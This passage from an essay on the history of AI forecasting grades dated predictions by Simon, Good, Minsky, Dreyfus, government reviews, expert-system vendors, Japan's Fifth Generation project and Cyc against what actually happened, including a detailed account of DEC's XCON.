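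The second forecast was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". No program had done so by 1967. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, forecast in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, and he was also wrong. Whether later results fulfil the second forecast depends on what "discover" means. Computers helped people prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, and in 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, which had been open since Herbert Robbins posed it in the 1930s. Neither result counts if "discover" means finding the statement as well as the proof.

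The words "new" and "important" are also hard to apply. According to Psychology Wiki, the Logic Theorist found a more elegant proof of theorem 2.85 than Whitehead and Russell's, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected it because the theorem was elementary.

The third forecast was that a computer would compose music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". When Simon spoke, the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing counterpoint in the style of Palestrina, and "a competent judge" had told him that the results were aesthetically interesting. One lenient critic could therefore have fulfilled the forecast almost immediately. Simon didn't say how many critics had to agree, whether they could know that a machine wrote the piece, or how much credit belonged to the programmer. In 1997, Sullivan could not name an example that met the forecast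 and asked other members of the list to suggest one.

The fourth prediction was that most psychological theories would be written as programs, or at least as "qualitative statements" about what programs are like. This was clearly false in 1967. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on Mind as Computer*, found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was still running no simulations of thinking in 1969, even though one of its founders favoured the new approach. Its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, including 56 hours of debugging and maintenance. Psychologists widely accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s.

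That acceptance may have fulfilled the forecast in the 1980s if the forecast's second half, which allows qualitative statements about programs, covers a theory that memory works by storing and retrieving information. If most theories have to be programs that somebody can run, the forecast has probably never come true.

In Rapaport and Simon's email exchange *Citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. None had clearly come true by the date he gave for it, though his assessment is defensible if the question is which feats computers would eventually manage.

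### Dates for human-level AI

Simon also made a much larger claim in his talk, that machines would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". This claim has no date, so it isn't a forecast in the sense used here. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating without defining the terms. Simon and Newell replied that they were using the words in exactly the sense that applies to people.

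Others did give dates. In an earlier review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original sources. I. J. Good was a British mathematician and codebreaker, and Marvin Minsky was one of the founders of AI research in the United States.

| Stated in | Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Good | "A really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989), if it happens within 100 years |
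| 1961 | Minsky | Machines surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" they "may" |
| 1962 | Good | A machine that sets off explosive progress in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | By 2000, "more probable than not" |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" |
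| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, plus or minus 10 years |

Good's 1962 date rested on an argument about evolution. Human babies are the product of billions of years of evolution, but our ancestors were human for only about a million of those years. He concluded that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could educate this machine and ask it to design a better one. He put the cost at $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

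No machine of the kind Good described existed in 1978, in 2000 or in 2004, the end of his last range. His central date also moved, from 20 years away in 1959 to 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970. The 1965 forecast is unusual because it includes something like a probability. "More probable than not" means above 50%, so its Brier score is worse than 0.25, the score for a 50% forecast. In 1959 Good also thought it "odds on" that people would build a useful artificial brain within 100 years. That forecast cannot be proved wrong before 2059.

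Minsky's claims are harder to grade. A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, so his 1967 prediction came due in the 1990s, when AI was plainly not "substantially solved". His 1961 remark used the word "may", so it could not have failed, even though he died in 2016 without seeing such a machine.

In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported a more cautious estimate from a group studying the future needs of the US Air Force. The group thought that machines alone could not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance before 1980. The date is close to Good's, but the achievement is far smaller. The group also meant 1980 as the earliest likely date, and it held up well as a lower bound. Licklider used the estimate to argue that people and computers should work as partners in the meantime, a period he said might last 10 years or 500.

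Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programming within 10 or 20 years. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Minsky said in a 1961 panel discussion that he would bet that an IBM 704, an early mainframe, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long it would take to settle the bet.

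The famous quotations probably make the field look more optimistic than it was. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no timetable, and he suspects that doubters had less reason to write one down. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in 1972, their opinions varied widely. But some optimism may also have gone unrecorded at the time. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that John McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

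### Two famous quotations

Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The sentence is part of an argument about comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever has the greatest relative advantage in it. Suppose a machine is 100 times as productive as a person at bookkeeping and twice as productive at digging. A firm with few machines does best to put them all on bookkeeping and pay people to dig. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and some face-to-face services. Later writers often quote his sentence without this argument, as a column in Communications of the ACM did.

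Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI. The context seems to support a narrower correction. It rules out the common reading that Simon expected machines to take all the jobs, but this corrects only his forecast about deployment. Comparative advantage applies even when machines are better than people at everything, so the passage doesn't change his separate forecast about capability, which was false in 1980.

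The other quotation comes from a November 1970 article by Brad Darrach in *Life* magazine. According to Darrach, Minsky told him that "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away, and that it would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997.

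There are good reasons to doubt Darrach. He misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot the article was about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context.

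Minsky later said that at the time he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take from four to 400 years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying this before 1981, or of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977. The *Life* quotation is too doubtful to count as a failed forecast, but leaving it out doesn't improve Minsky's record much, because he published the 1967 forecast himself.

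### Dreyfus and his critics

The RAND Corporation, a research organization where Newell had worked, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its AI research. Dreyfus's brother worked there as a computer specialist, according to Brey (2001). In the resulting report, Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had some early success with mercury and then spent centuries failing to make gold.

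Dreyfus illustrated his main argument with a bet on a horse race. A bettor usually looks at the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. Occasionally something else decides the race, such as an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. People keep such possibilities at the edge of their attention without listing them. A program would have to either check every fact that might matter and never finish, or ignore most of them and sometimes miss the one that decided the race.

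He then sorted intelligent activities by how far he thought digital computers could go. He thought rote association and simple formal tasks, such as checkers and elementary logic, were within reach. He expected only limited progress in chess, Go and harder mathematics. Understanding everyday language, solving loosely defined problems and recognizing varied or distorted patterns were out of reach altogether, and he wrote that progress in these areas would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer. The report gives no dates, but he wrote that "the boundary is near".

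Dreyfus's predictions were more accurate than Simon's for the next decade or so. Programs that searched with hand-written heuristics did not master language or everyday reasoning. Dreyfus also recommended pairing people with computers, and predicted that a chess player who could use a machine to check variations would be "a formidable opponent".

Dreyfus's claims about digital computers in general have fared badly. Deep Blue was a digital computer, and so are the machines that run today's translation and image-recognition systems. In his course slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) reviewed the four fields in which Dreyfus had found stagnation. He judged that neural networks now outperformed people in game playing, translation and pattern recognition, but not yet in problem solving. Dreyfus had drawn on Shannon's suggestion that such tasks might need a computer in which no single component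 does an easily described job. Neural networks fit that description rather well, but they run as software on ordinary digital chips.

Muehlhauser judges that the criticisms of 1960s methods in Dreyfus's report were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", and finds this impressive in hindsight. He takes "digital computer" in the report to mean, loosely, one programmed with the symbolic techniques of the day. Some passages support that reading, but Dreyfus also wrote that the long-run answer was "non-digital automata", which is a claim about hardware. That prediction about what would replace the symbolic programs was wrong.

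AI researchers were much less impressed. Newell and Simon criticized the report vigorously, and Seymour Papert of MIT wrote the longest reply. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, separated three claims: that computers have some limit in principle, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit lay close to what programs could already do. He argued that the first claim meant little unless Dreyfus could say where the limit was. As for stagnation, Dreyfus had relied mostly on early papers from anthologies, and an MIT chess program had since beaten him. Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a million times their capacity could do.

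Papert also defended Simon against a charge of dishonesty, and on this he seems to have been right. Dreyfus had accused Simon of hiding the failures of his chess program and of implying, in a 1962 article, that the chess forecast had almost come true. Papert replied that the article was about rules that human players had followed to find checkmates. Four months after the article, Newell, Shaw and Simon described the existing chess programs as "mediocre".

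Papert was right about what digital computers could eventually do, but he gave no timetable, so a funder in 1968 could not have used his reply to judge whether to expect results in five years or fifty. Muehlhauser thinks that AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus or misrepresented him. He guesses that after 40 hours of reading he would have held views close to those of Shannon and Pierce at the time, but admits that after fewer than 15 he might have been swept up in the optimism.

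### Two official verdicts

Machine translation was the most expensive early disappointment. Five US government agencies spent about $16 million on it in the decade after the first mechanical dictionary appeared in 1954, according to Dreyfus. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought that quick early progress had misled researchers, who had solved many problems but only the easy ones. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects, according to the textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes.

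In its forecast, the committee didn't put a number on "immediate" or specify how good a translation had to be. Shannon had written in 1963 that programs already translated well enough for a reader to get the general idea, despite frequent errors. By that standard, the forecast was out of date when the committee made it. If a translation has to need no human correction, the forecast held for decades. Under either standard, it was not evidence about the long run, and people now use machine translation every day.

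The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the British government in 1973. He saw little prospect of general-purpose robots, and his best-known objection was the "combinatorial explosion", the speed at which possibilities multiply as a problem grows. In chess, for example, about 20 choices at each turn lead to 400 possible positions after two moves and 8,000 after three. His doubts about general-purpose machines held up through the 1970s. One historian of the field wrote that by the end of the decade the intelligent machine seemed no closer than it had ten years before.

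The government used Lighthill's report to end support for AI research at all but two universities, in effect predicting that little of the work would soon produce useful results. That prediction looked worse within about ten years. Companies had begun to make money from expert systems, and Britain restored the funding in the 1980s after another official review, the Alvey report. Expert systems are narrow, however, so their success is stronger evidence against the cuts than against Lighthill's claims about general-purpose machines.

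## Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project

The expert systems that companies began to use around 1980 mostly avoided Lighthill's "combinatorial explosion". Their builders wrote down what a specialist would do in each situation, so the programs rarely had to search through possibilities. The best-known example is R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) called XCON.

### Three rules for a computer order

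Suppose a customer orders one disk drive and a computer whose cabinet has a free slot. The drive needs a controller board and a cable, and the customer has forgotten both. An expert system could complete the order with three rules:

> Rule 1: If the order includes a disk drive but no controller, add a controller.
>
> Rule 2: If a controller has no place yet and the cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
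>
> Rule 3: If a controller is in its slot and a drive is not connected to it, add a cable and connect the drive.

The program keeps a list of facts about the order. It compares the rules with the list, carries out a rule whose conditions are true, updates the list and repeats. At first only rule 1 applies. Once the order includes a controller, rule 2 applies, and once the controller is in its slot, rule 3 does. After rule 3, no rule applies, and the program stops with a complete order.

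If one model of drive needs a longer cable, a specialist can add a fourth rule for that model without changing the others. When a general rule and a more specific one both apply, the program uses the specific one.

XCON's real rules were longer. One rule for placing a circuit board had eight conditions, including the number of free slots and the electrical load already on them. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each, but XCON rarely had to undo a step.

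### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

Most computer makers sold standard models with a few options, but DEC let customers combine hundreds of parts. Some orders included incompatible parts or lacked essential ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, according to *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a DEC employee. The company had tried and failed several times to automate the work with conventional programs.

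John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on XCON in December 1978. By April 1979 he had a prototype with about 250 rules that could configure simple orders. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott recalls guessing that the prototype had half the knowledge it needed and that an adequate version would take another four or five months. His guess "somehow became a commitment" to deliver, by the end of September, a program that could configure at least 75% of orders correctly and that people could easily extend to handle the rest.

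McDermott met the deadline with a day and a half to spare, although the program needed 750 rules rather than the 500 his guess implied. Few other AI predictions of the period had a deadline, a numerical threshold and a customer with a reason to check the result.

DEC then ran the program on its 50 most recent orders and had six experts examine the results. They found 12 mistakes, so at least 38 orders, or 76%, had none. The developers corrected errors after every ten orders, so this score isn't for the September version alone. On the other hand, ten of the mistakes concerned details that the people doing the job never worked out. The experts thought XCON would probably do better than people, who have lapses of attention, but the test didn't compare the two.

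DEC began using XCON regularly in January 1980. Some later accounts give 1981, perhaps because DEC spent much of 1980 deciding how to fit the program into its organization and only took over responsibility for it in January 1981.

XCON also benefited from McDermott's choice to start with the VAX-11/780. DEC had more trouble with an older line of computers, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many parts. McDermott later thought XCON would probably never have been adopted if he had started with the PDP-11. A base rate for "expert systems that tackled configuration" would therefore depend on which computers the builders happened to choose.

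XCON kept growing after DEC took it over:

| Date | Rules | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | Simple orders for one VAX model |
| September 1979 | About 750 | Most orders for that model |
| About 1981 | About 1,000 | DEC's own staff now maintained it |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 computers made in the United States, and some others |
| 1987 | 6,200 | DEC was writing a successor |

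Building the first usable version of XCON took less than a year of one person's work. Keeping it correct was much harder, because DEC's products kept changing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC designed a new language, RIME, for its successor. An AT&T paper (Wright, 1993) also describes the maintenance as expensive.

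Most of DEC's first maintenance group were engineers with no background in AI, and none of them knew the language McDermott had written the program in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. DEC later set up a training programme with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

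### Where the $40 million came from

XCON was saving DEC "an estimated $40 million a year" by 1986, according to a textbook passage by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes. The passage doesn't state who made the estimate or what the savings were measured against. *Putting Knowledge to Work*, a late-1980s Time article, gives $25 million. The two figures may cover different years or different kinds of savings.

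DEC is the most likely source of both numbers, since an estimate would require its records of orders and assembly. DEC also stood to benefit from a high estimate, because it sold computers to AI developers and XCON had given it a reputation as a leading user of AI.

If the estimate compares XCON with the technical editors, it has the same weakness as the parcel carrier's comparison with hand-planned routes. This matters less here because DEC had no ordinary program to use instead. McDermott thought it unlikely that traditional tools could have produced a working program nearly as quickly, but he was judging what was possible around 1980. By 1986 DEC had spent years writing down exactly how to configure its computers, and another kind of program might have used that knowledge.

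DEC could also have sold fewer combinations of parts, as its competitors did. This would have prevented many errors without AI, though DEC might have lost customers who wanted the choice. An estimate of XCON's contribution based only on faster assembly and fewer mistakes would leave out this trade-off. It would also be too high if it excluded the cost of employing and training the maintenance staff.

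XCON clearly reached sustained deployment on the scale from pilot to net effect. DEC, a company outside the university, relied on it for years and paid its own staff to maintain it. XCON very probably had a net effect on DEC too, given that the alternatives had failed, but the size of that effect is unknown. A saving at one manufacturer also doesn't amount to an effect on the computer industry. Even a saving of $40 million was only about half of one percent of DEC's 1986 revenue of roughly $7.6 billion.

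### How far expert systems spread

By 1988 DEC had 40 expert systems in use, according to Russell and Norvig. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, and they were saving it an estimated $10 million a year. That averages $100,000 per system in use, or 1/400 of the larger estimate for XCON. Many were small programs that took one person about a month to build.

DuPont's programs reached sustained deployment if the company relied on them for at least a year. The 500 still in development had not even reached the pilot stage. The $10 million figure does not show how much DuPont would have saved with ordinary software, and it was tiny compared with the company's annual sales of roughly $30 billion.

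Some companies claimed very large savings. Time reported that IBM's DEFT, which diagnosed faults in disk drives during final testing, cost about $100,000 to develop and was said to save $12 million a year. At that rate it would have paid for itself in about three days. A return that large is possible if engineers had been spending a lot of time on a simple problem, but it also suggests that the savings were measured against earlier practice and that the $100,000 left out later costs.

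Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was more about commercially useful programs for narrow tasks than about human-level AI. Business forecasts of the time fit that description. The consultancy Butler Cox (1987) told clients that expert systems had moved "beyond the experimental stage" and were in use in many business sectors. It expected companies to have a "limited window of opportunity" to gain a competitive advantage, but didn't say when the window would close or how to measure the advantage.

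The conference paper *Small tailored expert systems for private companies* quotes a forecast by Paul Harmon and David King that is easier to check. They divided companies into "cutting-edge", "advanced" and "normal", and predicted that by 1990 normal companies would have small expert systems, with 100 to 500 rules, in daily use. Harmon later edited a newsletter that reviewed the market in *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990). The review drew on information from vendors and conversations with selected companies that used expert systems, a method the newsletter called "less than scientific". Conversations with existing users can't show what share of normal companies had adopted the technology.

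If "normal companies" means typical firms, the forecast almost certainly failed. The United States had about five million firms with employees, so even 50,000 small systems, each at a different firm, would have reached only 1% of them. If the forecast required only a few ordinary companies, it succeeded.

DuPont expected to have 2,000 expert systems by 1990, up from 200 when Time wrote about it. That forecast has a date and a number, but whether it came true would depend on what DuPont counted as a system. A 100-rule program that one engineer consulted occasionally would count as much as a system like XCON.

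Gill (1995) mentions a Wall Street forecast of a $4 billion market for expert systems. The actual market was around $400 million.

Some contemporaries expected the disappointment. Writing about Charles Babbage's planned computing machine in the 1840s, Ada Lovelace observed that people tend to overrate a new development at first and undervalue it later. INPUT (1985), a market research firm, cited her observation and was certain that expert systems would follow the same course. It admitted that it couldn't tell how far along that course they were, which an investor in 1985 needed to know.

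### How long the systems lasted

In *Early Expert-Systems* (1995), Gill followed up systems that a 1987 catalogue had listed as commercial applications. He located a subset of them by telephone and collected detailed information on each. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, but about a third continued to thrive.

One third of the systems survived after five years, so if the losses came at a steady rate, about 20% of the remaining systems disappeared each year. This is one of the few base rates for AI deployment that come from following a list of systems forward in time, whereas the weapons studies began with successes and worked backwards.

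The sample probably favours systems that survived, because a system had to be prominent enough to appear in the catalogue and Gill had to find someone who could tell him about it. But some catalogue entries may never have been in regular use, since Gill notes that many well-publicized applications proved to be "pure hype", and including those would make survival look worse. The result also lacks a comparison with ordinary business software, which companies replace too.

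Gill found that users often didn't accept the systems, developers left, organizations struggled to move from building a system to maintaining it, and company priorities changed. These problems mattered more than technical failure or a failure to save money. DEC had faced two of them with XCON and solved them by training a staff, which a company with one small system could hardly justify.

An expert system can pay for itself and still be abandoned. If DEFT really saved IBM $12 million a year, the company could have dropped it after a month and still made a profit. A list of systems working in one year is therefore a poor guide to what firms will be using five years later, and it would be wrong to treat every system in DuPont's 1988 total as a lasting change in how the company worked.

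Published accounts give an even more favourable picture, because companies and researchers are more likely to write about a successful program than about one that people stopped using after its developer left. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use. DuPont alone had about a quarter of that number in 1988, so many systems probably never appeared in print.

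### Japan's ten-year plan

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The name distinguished the machines from four earlier generations of hardware. Its planners wanted computers that could converse in ordinary language, translate, interpret pictures and reason from large stores of knowledge. These aims were much broader than checking orders, so the project is a partial exception to the period's focus on narrow commercial uses.

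The plan had a schedule, but "intelligent" was no more precise a criterion for judging the prediction than it had been in the 1960s. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, built experimental computers in which many processors worked in parallel, along with programming languages based on formal logic. It could reasonably claim to have met part of its hardware goal, but it did not produce machines that could converse or translate as well as its planners had described.

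The Wikipedia article *AI winter* lists "the quiet disappearance" of the Fifth Generation project's original goals among the setbacks of the 1990s. The project's specialized computers never became a significant commercial product, partly because ordinary computers were improving quickly. Judged by its machines, the project demonstrated a capability but did not reach sustained deployment in industry. It may also have influenced industry through the researchers it trained.

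The project's clearest effect was on other countries' plans. In response to Japan's announcement, American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium that later housed Cyc. The forecast of intelligent computers therefore changed spending long before anyone could judge its accuracy.

### Strategic Computing and DART

In 1983 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started its own programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its three demonstration applications were a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. These concrete tasks made failure easier to recognize than a general promise of intelligent computers would have.

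The vehicle and the pilot's assistant reached the demonstration stage but did not enter regular service. The naval work got as far as trials with fleet staff, which puts it at the pilot grade. In 1988 the initiative cancelled new spending on AI, according to the *AI winter* article. All three applications fell short of what DARPA had set out to deliver, though they may have influenced later military software.

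Defenders of DARPA's AI spending cite DART, a program that helped the American military plan the movement of troops and supplies around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA claimed that DART alone had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI over 30 years. DART was not one of Strategic Computing's three stated applications, so its success doesn't make the forecasts for those applications correct.

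DART was used in practice and may have had a substantial net effect, but the repayment claim came from DARPA, which had funded the research. To check it, a grader would need the total AI budget, a monetary value for faster military planning, and an estimate of what planners could have done with a good database and ordinary scheduling software. The grader would also have to separate the contribution of DARPA's older research from that of the people who built DART. Without those figures, the claim is evidence that DART was deployed, but only weak evidence of the size of the return.

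### The 1984 panel on an "AI Winter"

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel at its 1984 conference on whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired the panel, which also included John McDermott, the developer of XCON.

Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine that within five years Strategic Computing had collapsed, Japan had given up on the Fifth Generation, every AI start-up had failed and researchers were renaming their projects to get funding. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He wanted the field to guard against it but didn't think it was likely to happen, "nor even a milder version of it".

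The milder version happened roughly when he said it would. The market for Lisp machines, computers designed for the language that most AI researchers used, collapsed in 1987, and Strategic Computing's cuts followed a year later. Expert systems did not reach their low point until about 1993. DEC and many other companies were still using them in 1989, so the worst case did not occur.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was the most worried member of the panel. He expected companies to staff their AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject, then grow impatient with the results and complain to senior officials at the Defense Department, which would hurt research funding. He was right that companies would be disappointed, but the order of events doesn't show that their complaints caused the government's cuts.

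Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly predicted a "shakeout" among companies that made AI computers and expert systems. He also expected the government to sustain its funding and probably increase it. An audience member reminded him that DARPA had cut back its speech recognition research in the 1970s after people came to see a five-year project as a failure. Ohlander put the chances of something similar happening again at "nil". Strategic Computing cancelled its new AI spending four years later.

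John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would turn against AI. In his experience, potential customers had modest expectations, and he often described a more ambitious role for a system than they had in mind. When someone in the audience asked for successful systems other than XCON, he named several but did not know how much money most of them were saving. He said DEC itself had four or five more in use, and predicted that the list would be much longer in a few years. He was right, as DEC alone had 40 by 1988.

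The *AI winter* article says that Schank and Marvin Minsky warned of the coming collapse at the meeting, but Minsky was not on the panel. McDermott and colleagues also record a wider range of opinion. Several people with direct knowledge of the projects considered the danger and judged it small.

One participant from a large company said his four-person group was already dropping the term "AI" and replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems". B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University added that a company might analyze a specialist's knowledge to build an expert system, then find that a simple program was enough. He thought AI should get some of the credit for that program. A count of expert systems would miss the renamed programs and the simple ones, so use probably declined less than the label did.

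## Cyc's published schedule, 1985 to 2016

XCON's rules covered only computer parts. In 1984 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began Cyc, a project to write rules about everyday life in general, at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, the American response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Cyc became a company, Cycorp, in 1995, and Lenat worked on it until his death in 2023. Over three decades he gave several dates for when Cyc would start learning for itself, so his forecasts show how one project's deadline moved as it approached.

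### Why people had to type in the facts

Lenat said in WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994) that almost every branch of AI had hit "the same brick wall" around 1983, because its programs lacked common sense. A medical expert system might conclude that a rusty car had measles if the user reported reddish spots, because it had no rule that cars don't fall ill.

Lenat's own programs had run into a related problem. AM started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, rediscovered the prime numbers, and then ran out of interesting things to try. Its successor, Eurisko, could invent new rules of thumb, but it also eventually ran out of interesting things to try. Lenat decided that a program needs a great deal of general knowledge before it can learn much more.

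Lenat (1995) illustrated the difficulty in *CYC* with the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Readers take "they" to mean the police, or the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated", because they know how police and demonstrators usually behave. A program without that knowledge can't understand the sentence, so it can't pick up the knowledge by reading either. Lenat's solution was to have people enter the first facts by hand.

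An example in the project's first published plan, by Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, shows what they had to enter. It consists of two short sentences: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon, although neither sentence mentions it. A program could reach the same conclusion from one general rule, given here in simplified form:

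> Rule: For every person *x* and every event *e*, if *x* reacted to *e*, then *x* was alive after *e*.
>
> Fact: Wellington reacted to Napoleon's death.
>
> Conclusion: Wellington was alive after Napoleon's death.

The program reaches the conclusion by substituting "Wellington" for *x* and "Napoleon's death" for *e*. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Douglas Lenat*, Lenat credits philosophers of a century ago and earlier with the formal language that makes such mechanical steps possible. The same rule works for a widow or a football fan, but explaining how Wellington heard the news takes further rules about newspapers, famous people and why people pass on gossip.

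Most everyday rules also have exceptions. You can usually see a person's nose but not their heart, except during heart surgery. Cyc therefore treats most of its *assertions*, the facts and rules in its knowledge base, as true by default and only in a stated context.

Lenat expected each new fact to be easier to add than the last. Someone entering an article on Britannia metal could copy the entry for pewter, a similar alloy, and change only what differed. Later, Cyc would roughly translate texts into logic and people would correct the translations. Lenat used the term *crossover* for the point at which Cyc could learn faster by reading than from people typing. After that, it would read on its own, and once it had absorbed what people knew, it would run experiments to find out more.

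### The plan of 1985

Lenat and colleagues planned to start with about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. Between 1988 and 1993, a team of 10 to 50 people would add the rest, about 30,000 articles, mostly of one paragraph each. Assuming each person entered a paragraph a day, they estimated this would take 150 person-years, or five years for 30 people. The estimate left out the first 400 articles and the first half of the common-sense knowledge, which the researchers planned to enter themselves before the larger team started in 1988. They expected to work much more slowly at this stage, but didn't estimate how many person-years it would take.

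Cyc's developers took more care than most forecasters of the time to let others check their progress. For each goal, they described a measure and said what they would do if they missed the goal. One measure was the number of new common-sense concepts that each article required. It was "dozens" in autumn 1985, and they guessed that it would settle at about 0.1 after the first few thousand articles. If it didn't fall, that would mean common sense was a much larger body of knowledge than they had assumed. A funder could have asked for that number years before the 1993 deadline.

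By 1990, however, the team had decided that the important knowledge was what encyclopedias leave out because readers already have it. The change was sensible, and the 1985 method had already included some of that knowledge. But the number of finished articles was now a poor measure of progress, so the project lost the milestone that outsiders could most easily have checked.

### The forecasts and their outcomes

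Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc* reconstructs the project's history from Lenat's papers, talks and press interviews. The table combines the forecasts in Liu's essay with those in the 1985 and 1995 papers and Lenat's date of 1989 for the crossover.

| Stated in | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | People have encoded about 30,000 encyclopedia articles | 1993 | Missed, after the team changed its target |
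| 1989 | Crossover, with "September 1, 1994" as a tongue-in-cheek exact date | End of 1994 | Missed |
| 1989 | Nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc | About 2000 | Missed |
| 1990 | The crossover is still on schedule | About 1995 | Missed |
| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for learning and for understanding language | About 2005 | Not fulfilled by Cyc, but too vague to score |
| 2001 | Cyc has 100 million assertions, as many as a typical person knows | 2007 | Missed: about 15 million in 2016 |
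| 2001 | Cyc has learned everything that humanity knows | 2011 | Missed |
| 2005 | Cyc underlies countless programs, which "could easily take another two decades" | 2025 or later | Not fulfilled so far |
| 2016 | Cyc is essentially done | 2016 | Depends on what "done" means |

Two of these entries are less clearly failures than the list suggests. Liu reports that in 1995 Lenat expected Cyc to start learning on its own within ten years, but in the article Lenat wrote only that "our hopes" for the next ten years were very high. When he spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" in 2016, he explained that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge, in fields such as finance or cancer medicine. Cyc may well have been done by that definition, but it didn't meet the standard of the original plan, which was a program that learns by reading.

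The forecasts for 2007 and 2011 relied on contributions from the public. In 2001 Cyc had about 1.5 million assertions, and Lenat expected internet users to enter 10 million in 2002 and more each year after that. Cycorp released part of the system as OpenCyc for people to use and extend. According to Liu, the only crowdsourcing that followed seems to have been an online game, launched in 2005, in which players marked statements as true or false. Cyc would have had to grow 67-fold in six years to reach 100 million assertions, and it had no large group of volunteers.

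Estimates of how much knowledge Cyc needed also changed. In 1995 Lenat recalled that the plan had been to enter a million axioms by hand, after which Cyc could begin learning from text in the mid-1990s. A 1991 magazine article put the break-even point at 10 million facts. In 2015 Lenat said that Cyc was 95% of the way to the crossover, with 15 million assertions.

If Lenat correctly recalled the original target as a million facts, the team met it almost exactly on time, since Cyc had about a million axioms by 1995. Yet Cyc did not start learning by reading. That failure is worse for his theory than a missed target would have been, because a shortage of money or staff can't explain it. But Lenat may have remembered the target as a million because Cyc had just reached that number.

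Around 1990 the team had used a very different estimate, that its million assertions were 0.1% of common sense and that the crossover would need between 10% and 50%. Reaching it by 1995 would have taken at least a hundredfold increase in five years, so anyone who compared the estimate with the schedule in 1990 could have seen that the project was not on track. The team spent much of those five years moving the knowledge into a more expressive language, and in 1995 the total was still about a million.

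### How fast the date slipped

In 1989 Lenat expected the crossover at the end of 1994. In 2001 he gave no date for the crossover, but he expected Cyc to know as much as a typical person by 2007, which is the nearest equivalent. The expected date slipped by about 12 years in the 12 years between the two forecasts, so the goal was about six years away both times.

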